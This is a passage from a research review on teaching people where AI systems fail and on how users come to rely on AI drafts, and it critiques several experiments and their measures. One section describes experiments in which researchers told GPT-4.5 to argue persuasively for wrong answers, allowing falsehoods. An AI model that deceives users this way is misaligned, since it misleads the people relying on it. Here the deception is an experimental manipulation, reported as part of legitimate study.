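A log can be misleading even when every entry is correct, because reviewers may catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose a team's drafts contain 100 wrong dates and 100 omissions, and reviewers catch 80 of the dates and 20 of the omissions. The log will contain four times as many wrong dates as omissions. If the team then checks dates more closely, the next log will be even more lopsided. Dividing each count by its detection rate would correct this (80 ÷ 0.8 and 20 ÷ 0.2 both give 100), but the team would first have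 to measure those rates.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

People can remember only so many warnings, so someone has to choose which patterns to pass on. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) propose two measures for choosing them. Coverage is the share of an AI's errors that fit a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of right ones among the cases that fit the pattern. A ratio of 1.0 means half of those cases are wrong, and 0.5 means a third are.

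Suppose an AI writes 200 letters and gets 40 wrong. A narrow failure pattern might be letters that quote a date from an earlier email, and a broad one might be letters longer than half a page.

| | Letters | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Letters read per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pattern | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15/40 = 37.5% | 15/15 = 1.0 | 2 |
| Broad pattern | 150 | 36 | 114 | 36/40 = 90% | 36/114 = 0.32 | 4.2 |
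| All letters | 200 | 40 | 160 | 100% | 40/160 = 0.25 | 5 |

Only the narrow pattern is worth teaching. It covers far fewer of the wrong letters than the broad one, but a user who knows it can find 37.5% of them by reading 15% of all letters. The broad pattern, a warning about long letters, helps little. It applies to three quarters of all letters, and 24% of those are wrong, compared with 20% of letters overall.

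Of the 170 letters that don't fit the narrow pattern, 25 are still wrong, so a user can rely on the pattern to decide which letters to check first, but not when to stop checking. The broad pattern is useful only for identifying safer drafts, since just 4 of the 50 shorter letters (8%) are wrong.

The error ratio that justifies a warning depends on the potential harm. Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5, but note that 0.33 might deserve a warning in medical diagnosis. In Athavale's set of 40 questions, all five of GPT-4's inadequate answers were to complex medical questions, so that pattern has a coverage of 100% and an error ratio of 5/15, or 0.33. The pattern is less useful because most doctors would have guessed it.

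Better models may have fewer failure patterns to teach users. Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by the skill each one requires. Five skills passed the cut-off for GPT-3.5 and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one passed for GPT-4o, a stronger model, and it accounted for 11.2%, so a user who learned that pattern perfectly would have had no warning of nearly nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors. The patterns that remain in a very accurate AI may have low error ratios, and whether to teach them depends on how much damage the errors do.

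### Finding patterns automatically

Each maths problem had a label showing which skill it tested, but drafts at work usually have no such labels. Someone could read through the failures and look for what they have in common, but this is slow and people are not especially good at it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) followed an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which only half of the participants who tried to describe where an AI failed got it right. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for patterns.

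The simplest method is to give a language model all the cases the AI got wrong and ask what they have in common. Stringham and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and told it to avoid vague words such as "complex". They wanted descriptions like "requires addition with two-digit numbers", which let a user quickly recognise the cases they cover.

A list of failures alone can mislead, because a feature they all share, such as a customer's name in every letter, may be just as common among the successes. The second method, D5, therefore gives the model both groups. The model proposes many descriptions of what sets the failures apart, then checks each one against samples from both groups. A description scores well if it fits many failures and few successes.

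The third approach starts by grouping similar cases and only then asks for descriptions. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each case becomes a point in a space, and nearby points are cases of a similar kind. Mozannar and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called IntegrAI, to find where people should change how they use an AI:

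1. The algorithm turns every case into an embedding. It also needs to know the right answer, what the AI answered, what a person answered alone and whether people tended to rely on the AI there.
2. It looks for a region, defined by a centre and a radius, in which most cases call for the same decision, either to use the AI or to ignore it. The region must be neither too small nor too large, and following the decision must prevent a minimum number of errors that people would otherwise make.
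3. It adds such regions one at a time. Each new region has to improve on what people would achieve with the regions already found.
4. A language model describes the cases inside the region. The algorithm then searches for counterexamples, which are cases outside the region that resemble the description and cases inside that do not, and the model revises its wording to fit.

In an invented example of the last step, the first description might be "questions about medicine". If the AI answers anatomy questions well and those questions lie outside the region, the model might narrow the description to "questions about drug doses".

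Stringham and colleagues adapted IntegrAI to look only for an AI's failures. They also tested a second embedding method, mapper graphs, which builds a network of overlapping clusters and merges neighbouring clusters when doing so raises the product of coverage and error ratio. In the letters example, this product is higher for the narrow pattern (0.375) than for the broad one (0.28), which agrees with the argument above.

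They then tested whether each method could rediscover patterns they already knew from the labels. The tests covered five models on the school maths problems, and GPT-3.5 on the maths and health parts of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how closely the best description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The table gives the range and average of each method's results.

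| Method | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with failures only | 2.86 | 4.47 | 3.58 |
| Contrasting failures with successes (D5) | 2.40 | 3.43 | 2.98 |
| IntegrAI | 2.40 | 3.13 | 2.89 |
| Mapper graphs (no result for GPT-4o) | 1.67 | 4.53 | 3.25 |

On this scale, a description that scores 4 is generally detailed enough to teach, while one that scores 3 often lacks something important and can mislead. The simplest method did best on average but reached 4 on only one of the seven tests, and IntegrAI reached it on none. Giving the methods the AI's written reasoning along with its failures helped on some tests and hurt on others. Poor descriptions may be one reason an earlier attempt to teach people IntegrAI's patterns did not improve their results on the exam questions.

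Surprisingly, contrasting failures with successes did worse than looking at failures alone. The scoring may partly explain this, since it rewarded descriptions that matched the labels rather than those that best separated wrong answers from right ones. It also didn't penalize false alarms, so a method could produce several useless warnings alongside a good one without lowering its score. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the descriptions, and a current model might well write better ones.

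School maths is also an easy place to look for patterns, because each problem tests a named skill and has one right answer. A clinical note can be wrong in one line and right in the next, and its failures may depend on something outside the text, such as a noisy room. To use any of these methods, a hospital would first need a large set of notes with the errors marked, and any omission the markers missed would count as a success.

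## Does telling people about known failures improve their reliance?

Descriptions of an AI's failures have helped people use it better in some short laboratory tasks and made no difference in others. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such descriptions help people find errors in long drafts. Most of the evidence comes from three experiments in which people labelled images, judged hotel reviews or answered exam questions. Each has weaknesses that make its main result look stronger than it is.

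### Warnings that apply to everything

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 82% of participants had heard of hallucinations and 68% had come across them. Of those who had come across them, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, which doesn't help them spot an error in a well-written draft.

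Most users already know that AI can make mistakes, so they learn nothing new from a label with that warning. Blanchard and colleagues found that such general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they reviewed. In a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the AI's diagnostic advice. In another trial by Spearing and colleagues, a message about AI's unreliability lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

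General warnings sometimes help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. A disclaimer improved their use of the advice on the law school questions but not on the jars. Highlighting words the model was unsure of did not improve it on either task, and neither did giving advice that only implied the answer. In general, these measures made people follow both good and bad advice less often, which is natural when a warning gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

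### Descriptions shown beside the case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a more specific kind of warning called a behaviour description, a short statement of how an AI performs on a given type of case. They recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and excluded 16 who failed an attention check or scored very low.

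Each participant did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer for each item, and some saw both the answer and descriptions of the AI's behaviour. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose where it failed. They told participants that it was 90% accurate, but it was actually 73% accurate.

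| Items each person saw | AI accuracy | AI errors | Description shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary items | 95% | 1 | No |
| 5 of one weak kind, such as two species of wren | 40% | 3 | Yes |
| 5 of another weak kind, such as two species of woodpecker | 20% | 4 | Yes |
| All 30 | 73% | 8 | |

A description might be that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item, or that it confused two classes 80% of the time. Each description appeared on screen beside the items it applied to, so people didn't have to remember it or work out whether it was relevant.

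People who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people who worked alone, by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. The difference on the satellite images was not significant, probably because people got about 90% right without help.

The effect of the descriptions, though, is the difference between people who had them and people who saw only the AI's answers. That difference was not significant for overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the descriptions helped, but with about 25 people per group, it could easily have missed a real benefit.

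The descriptions were meant to help people correct the AI where it was weak. The experiment tested this on six kinds of item that the AI handled poorly, two per task, and the effect was clear for only one, the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without a description did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI, and with the description, accuracy recovered. Evidently people could tell the two species apart but deferred to the AI unless they were told that it could not. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the descriptions improved error detection and reliance across all three tasks, but these results don't support so broad a conclusion.

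On the reviews, the descriptions did not significantly change participants' accuracy on the flagged items, even though reversing the AI's answers would have helped. Because a review is either genuine or fake, if the AI is right only 20% of the time about reviews with more than three exclamation marks, always choosing the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. Participants did not seem to do this. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

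Cabrera and colleagues propose three rules for a good description:

- It should be actionable, so that it helps the user decide whether to override the AI and what to put instead.
- It should be simple, because people cope better with errors that are easy to define, and too much detail about a model can make its errors harder to spot.
- It should be significant, meaning that it covers only common or serious failures, because people who see constant alerts start to ignore them.

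These rules came from earlier research and guided the experiment's design, so the results don't test them. The reviews do illustrate the first rule, because a participant who read that the AI was bad at short reviews learned nothing about how to recognise a fake one. In a drafting tool, the warning "This assistant can struggle with long documents" has the same fault. A user would know what to do after reading "It often gets dates wrong when it summarises long email threads, so check each date against the original email."

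### More reliance where there is no warning

The descriptions also seemed to make people rely more on the AI for the other 20 items, which had no descriptions. On these items in the reviews task, people who saw only the AI's answers were about 13 points more accurate than people who worked alone, and those who also had descriptions were about 20 points more accurate than people who worked alone. Cabrera and colleagues had not expected this effect and call it the more consistent of the two. But the difference between the two groups with AI was again not statistically significant.

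The effect is plausible. Someone who sees an AI make unexplained mistakes may start to doubt all its answers, whereas a description of its failures confines the doubt to one kind of item. Participants also had good reason to rely on the AI for the other items, because an AI that is 90% accurate overall and only 20% to 40% accurate on the flagged items must be more than 90% accurate on the rest.

This extra reliance was safe because the flagged items contained seven of the AI's eight errors (87.5%). Real failure patterns may cover far less. GPT-4o's failure patterns in school maths covered 11.2% of its errors. An accurate warning can therefore do harm if people assume that unflagged items are correct.

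A warning could lower the total number of errors a reviewer catches, as the invented set of 200 letters from earlier illustrates. Forty of the letters are wrong, and a warning about quoted dates covers 15 of them. Suppose a reviewer without the warning catches 20 of the 40 errors. With the warning, she catches 12 of the 15 it covers, but she reads the other letters less carefully and catches only 5 of the remaining 25, for a total of 17.

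She could avoid this by saving time only on letters that the evidence shows to be safer, rather than on every letter without a warning. The warning could also mention that most errors occur elsewhere, though none of the three experiments tested that wording.

### Rules taught in advance

Mozannar and colleagues used real AI systems, so they had to discover the failures, which they did with their IntegrAI algorithm. They taught people what the algorithm found before testing them. In each lesson, participants answered an example while seeing the AI's answer, then learned whether their own answer and the AI's were right. They then read a rule about when to use or ignore the AI, with accuracy figures and more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

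In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with help from Faster R-CNN, an object-detection system from 2015. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Some participants also saw recommendations during the test whenever an item fitted one of the rules.

| Who answered | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
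|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, which was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People who took them were also faster (5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8) and chose the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time instead of 16.5%). On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference.

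It is less clear that the rules themselves caused the improvement on traffic lights. Another group practised on examples chosen by a different algorithm and received feedback, but never read any rules. They scored 80.4%. The gap between them and the people who had full lessons was 2.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be chance. Practice with feedback may explain much of the improvement.

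*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need such practice because reading about an AI's failures is not enough. It relies on psychological research in which people who saw weakened examples of manipulation became better at recognising it. The argument fits the traffic-light results, but it rests on an analogy between resisting persuasion and checking AI output, and the paper does not test it on AI users.

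Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why the lessons did not help with the exam questions. The AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so ignoring it would seldom have helped. GPT-3.5's explanations also sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, so people could notice those failures without a lesson. Every group, including those who had no lessons, also saw a card summarising the AI's performance overall and on certain kinds of case. The experiment therefore compared detailed teaching with a brief summary, and does not show what would happen to users who knew nothing about the AI's record.

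The on-screen recommendations showed no sign of a benefit when people saw them without lessons. Accuracy on the exam questions was about 5 points lower, though the fall was not significant after correction (p = 0.10), and people took 6 seconds longer per question. Unlike Cabrera's descriptions, which were true by design, these recommendations came from patterns that an algorithm had found in past data, and some may have been wrong for the question at hand.

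### Predicting when the AI will fail

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the lessons on exam questions had worked but that Mozannar and colleagues had measured the wrong thing. They reused questions and patterns from that study and added five questions that fitted none of the patterns. For each of the 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain, rather than answering the question. They then took lessons on GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

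Eighteen of the 20 participants scored higher the second time. The average gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0009) and large, at nearly nine tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.88). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 points on average, while those with it gained 11.

The average hides large differences between topics, some of which appear below.

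| Topic of question | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Questions that fitted no pattern | 0% | 63% |

Nearly all the topics whose scores improved were named in the lessons, but none of the four whose scores fell were (moral scenarios, machine learning, statistics and anatomy). Participants seem to have applied patterns to questions they did not fit. For example, they learned that the AI did well on questions related to sociology, and may have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards. They seem to have made the opposite mistake with machine learning and statistics, applying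 a warning about quantitative calculations to questions the AI could handle.

Misapplying a failure pattern can cause either overreliance or underreliance. Cabrera's participants could not make this mistake because the software matched each description to the relevant items. People who remember a list of patterns must do the matching themselves, which is harder when the descriptions are vague. A warning that an AI is unreliable on "financial matters" might lead one accountant to check everything and another to check only the tax calculations.

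The overall gain is also weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The study had no control group that judged the questions twice without relevant lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from seeing the same questions again. The participants were doctoral students in natural language processing from the researchers' circle and their friends, who may have tried harder than ordinary users. The researchers recruited them after pilots with online workers produced nonsensical answers and misunderstandings.

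A more serious problem is that the test marked answers as correct if they matched the rules in the lessons, which put people who had not yet seen the rules at a disadvantage. This is most obvious for the five questions that fitted no pattern. Nobody could have recognised them as such before the lessons, and the score rose from 0% to 63% afterwards. If all 20 questions counted equally, these five would have added about 16 points to the average score (5/20 × 63), which is most of the overall gain. The study shows that people can learn a set of rules and apply many of them, but it is much weaker evidence that they became better at predicting GPT-3.5's actual errors.

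A rule can also be sound but wrong about a particular question. At the cut-off Stringham and colleagues used to decide which patterns were worth teaching, the AI gets two out of three matching questions right. Someone who never used the AI on these questions would get full marks on this test but would miss two right answers for every wrong one they avoided.

### Which measure should count?

Mozannar and colleagues judged their lessons by team accuracy, the share of questions a person answers correctly with AI help. Stringham and colleagues object to this measure because a person can know the AI is probably wrong and still be unable to do better.

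Suppose an AI answers 40% of chemistry questions correctly, each question has four options, and the user knows no chemistry. If she accepts every answer, she will be right 40% of the time. If she rejects every answer and picks at random from the other three options, she will be right only 20% of the time, because the correct answer is among those three 60% of the time and she has a one in three chance of picking it. She does best by accepting the AI's answers, even though she knows each one is probably wrong. A lesson could therefore give her a perfect understanding of the AI's weakness in chemistry without changing her score.

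This may partly explain the results on the exam questions, where people alone scored only 52.8%. Bo and colleagues rejected MMLU for their own experiment for a related reason, calling its questions "fact-based, know-it-or-you-don't". On the traffic-light task, people were as accurate as the AI, so they could benefit from knowing when to ignore it.

But predicting failure is not enough either, because someone may expect an error and accept the output anyway. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires users to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Stringham's measure covers only a version of the first requirement. Team accuracy depends on both, but also on the user's own knowledge of the subject.

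Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis sorted the 22 experiments they reviewed into three views of what the term means, so two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven experiments, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

For drafts, it would make more sense to count the errors left in the finished document, the sound passages that the user needlessly changed, and the time spent. A user who predicts an error but leaves it in would get no credit under these measures. They would also reflect that people at work, unlike people taking a quiz, can usually look things up. A user who learns that an AI often gets dates wrong only needs to know where to find the right date. Knowledge of failure patterns may therefore be more useful for checkable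 facts in drafts than the exam results suggest.

### From short tasks to long drafts

Drafts are also harder than these tasks in other ways. In the experiments, each description applied to a whole item with a single answer. In a report, the reader may have to notice the one sentence in a hundred that fits a failure pattern. A description of omissions is even harder to use, because no sentence in the draft will fit it.

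The AIs in the experiments were also wrong more often than a good drafting tool is likely to be. Cabrera's simulated AI was wrong on 70% of the flagged items, so people who doubted it there were usually right. If a drafting tool gets only one flagged passage in 20 wrong, users who follow the warning will check 19 correct passages for each wrong one, and may stop checking.

The closest study of long, realistic work tested a different kind of teaching. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case designed to mislead the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The correct answer depended on details in a set of interviews, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain it.

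Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and training in how to use it effectively. The gap between the two AI groups could be chance, since groups of this size would differ by that much about 8% of the time even if the training had no effect. But there is no sign that the training helped. In Rismani and colleagues' cover-letter experiment, people who had learned how the assistant worked also made more errors.

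The training did not cover GPT-4's failure patterns, so this result is not evidence against teaching them. Consultants who used AI wrote recommendations that scored higher for coherence (about 7, compared with 5.9 for those who did not), so a manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have preferred the groups that were more often wrong.

Work on code also comes close to the question but does not answer it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students on a C programming course at the University of Auckland corrected AI-generated code, some of which contained deliberately inserted bugs. The instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully. This is realistic practice in finding errors, but the warning did not specify which mistakes to expect.

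Even a good description of a known failure may not be enough if users can't recognise the error when they see it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers AI-generated assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They already knew which lines to judge. A failure pattern could save users some of the work of finding such lines, but they would still need a better way to check them, such as running the code on an example with a known answer.

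In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, 44.8% said they read AI-generated code but expect to miss subtle errors. A description such as "the assistant often mishandles empty lists" would be more useful to them if it came with a test that runs the code on an empty list.

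## Can people learn an AI's failures from their own use of it?

People can learn roughly how reliable an AI is overall if someone promptly tells them which of its answers were wrong. Learning where it fails is harder, and in the experiments people did this well only when the failures followed a simple, consistent rule. In everyday drafting, people seldom get prompt feedback, and the AI's failures seldom follow such a rule.

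An office manager's AI assistant might get dates wrong when it summarises long email threads. To learn this from her own use, she has to discover that some summaries were wrong and notice that those came from long threads rather than, say, threads about travel. She then has to apply the lesson to the right summaries in future. Researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly with quiz questions and games instead of drafts.

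### Learning with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on what people learn from an advisor's track record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a real billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard enough that students got only about half right, as they would by guessing.

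Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, asked it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to state falsehoods. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants adopted its answer.

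The experiments differed in a few ways:

- In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The last question was one they felt unsure about.
- In Experiment 2, 128 students did the same task without learning the correct answers.
- In Experiment 3, chance decided which of 420 students got feedback. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint from the assistant instead of having a conversation.
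- In Experiment 4, adults recruited online all got feedback. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant who played the advisor.

The table gives the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer in the last round, grouped by how often the advisor had been right before.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback? | Always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
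| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who got feedback followed an assistant that had always been right far more often than one that had always been wrong, but without feedback the assistant's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, people without feedback followed the assistant that had always been wrong slightly more often (48% against 38%), but the two groups together had fewer than 100 people, so the gap could easily be chance.

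The assistant was wrong in every one of those last conversations, so the 67% means that two thirds of the people who had seen it succeed four times gave up a correct answer. Students had been 95% sure of these answers on average. It is sensible to follow an assistant that has been right four times out of four, but feedback had taught these students only that the assistant was good in general, which seems to have made them easier to mislead the first time it was wrong.

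Feedback also had a limited effect on people who felt unsure of their own answer. In Experiment 1, 61% still adopted the assistant's answer after seeing it be wrong four times in a row, even though they had read a general warning that it might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically.

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust it at first and rely on it more as it proved itself. In Experiment 4, 83% of people adopted the AI's answer the first time it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisors. In Experiment 2, where nobody told participants the correct answers, reliance did not change systematically over the first four conversations.

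Even without feedback, people picked up some signs of unreliability. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, students who got no feedback and disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet students who had heard four bad arguments were no more sceptical of the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. Someone who fixes an odd sentence in a draft could likewise think no more about it.

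The percentages probably don't carry over to drafting. Nobody instructs a drafting tool to argue for a wrong answer as persuasively as it can, and the students earned nothing extra for being right. They also had only five short conversations, while people at work may use the same assistant for months. The effect of feedback is better supported, because it appeared in Experiment 3, where feedback was randomly assigned.

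### What people find out about their drafts

Real users rarely get feedback as prompt and clear as these students got. Jones and colleagues point out that people often consult an AI about things they don't know, which makes its errors hard for them to spot. The consequences of financial or career advice may take months to appear and depend on many other things. Some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

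With most drafts, users have trouble finding out whether the AI made a mistake. A man who hears nothing after sending an AI-drafted job application can't tell whether the letter was at fault. A nurse whose AI-drafted message gives a patient outdated advice may never learn of the error if the patient doesn't come back. Omissions are especially unlikely to be discovered. Even when somebody complains, the complaint may concern the whole document, leaving the user to work out which statement caused it.

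How much feedback people get also depends on how much they check. Suppose an AI gets 10 drafts in 100 wrong. A user who carefully checks all 100 will find about ten bad drafts, while a user who checks ten at random will find about one. If the second user assumes the other 90 were fine because nobody complained, she will conclude that the AI is wrong 1% of the time, which gives her a reason to check even less. She can avoid this mistake by counting only the drafts she checked, where the error rate was one in ten.

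Programming is a partial exception, since a program that crashes gives feedback within seconds. Lawyers also get clear feedback when a judge finds an invented case in a brief, but it comes too late to protect the client and may come only once. Someone who drafts condolence letters may get no useful feedback.

### Finding the pattern in the errors

A user who learns about every error still has to work out what the errors have in common. Bansal and colleagues used their assembly-line game, which gave feedback after every decision, to test whether people can do this. For each object, players could either accept the judgement of a simulated AI called Marvin or press a button that always produced the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting Marvin's judgement earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong.

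Players could not learn to recognise defects, because the game assigned defects at random. They could make money only by learning when Marvin failed. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper about the same game, Marvin was initially right 80% of the time, so someone who always accepted its judgement would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

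When Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else, one worker took about 45 rounds to learn the pattern. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to reject Marvin's judgement on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too, but wrongly accepted Marvin's judgement on another red one. Once she had worked out that colour was irrelevant, she made the best choice every time.

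On average, workers also improved with practice, but their earnings depended on the rule behind Marvin's failures. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, since each error then had more possible explanations.

Bansal and colleagues also varied how consistently Marvin failed. In three versions, it failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and was right about everything else. The share of workers who made the best choice rose over time in these versions, although less consistent errors were harder to learn from. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share stayed close to 50%, with little sign of learning.

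The payoffs may explain part of this. When Marvin was wrong about 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its judgement on them earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right about them. Workers lost very little by pressing the button instead, so they had less reason to learn the difference. Each version had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some slow learners, which would make learning look easier than it is.

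Even so, the rule that people failed to learn was much more clear-cut than most failure patterns in real drafts. On objects that fitted the rule, Marvin was wrong 85 times for every 15 times it was right. That error ratio of 5.7 is more than ten times the cut-off of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used for patterns worth teaching. A pattern can therefore be well worth teaching but very hard to discover from experience.

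In the invented set of 200 letters from earlier, 40 are wrong, and 15 of those fit the pattern of quoting a date from an earlier email. Even a user who caught every error would find only about four in her first 20 letters, of which one or two would fit the pattern. She would also see one or two letters that quoted a date and were fine. That is too small a sample to show clearly that dates are a problem. The pattern would be easier to see after all 200 letters, but only if she had kept a record of the errors.

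People can miss a pattern even when someone sorts the results for them. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. Each set covered a single topic, either art history, video games, cities or maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of an AI or another person. Two thirds then saw the real scores, and everyone could earn a bonus for accurately estimating the other player's score. The AIs were language models available in January 2023.

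Participants who saw the scores adjusted their estimates of the AI's overall accuracy quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that, but didn't fully reach its true level. At the end they still rated it slightly higher than a person of about the same accuracy. They learned much less about its strengths and weaknesses. They came to expect different scores in different topics, but their estimates stayed too close to the AI's overall average.

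After one round with a weak AI, participants lowered their expectations in all four topics, including maths and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. They were more willing to believe that a person, rather than an AI, could be good at one topic and bad at another, although the AIs and people in the study had similar mixtures of strengths. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. Each participant saw only four sets per topic, so more practice might have helped, but those scores came with clear topic labels, which drafts at work don't have.

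This bias could lead people to trust an assistant too little or too much. Someone who finds an invented reference in an AI-drafted report may start to distrust the report's grammar, which is probably fine. After a run of well-written emails, the same person may trust the assistant with a budget.

### How far people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of how it will do on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

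For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. This is often sensible, since a right answer about a television comedy is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when they would. It predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. People learned little from seeing an AI answer an easy question correctly, but an error on an easy question could make them doubt its answers to hard ones.

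Language models often don't meet these expectations. People who saw a model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do simple arithmetic, but Llama-2, a model from 2023, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. A user who expected the model's abilities to go together as a person's usually do would have been wrong both times.

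Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight language models. GPT-4, the most capable, matched best if people were assumed to use a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. It came last if they had to be 99% sure first. The researchers conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes are serious. This is plausible, but the models differed little in the 99% comparison, where the best scored 0.392 and the worst 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores also relied on predicted beliefs, so they don't show that anyone misused GPT-4 in practice.

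If people expect tasks that are easy for them to be easy for an AI, errors on easy tasks should damage their trust more than errors on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them. The researchers had planted the errors in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

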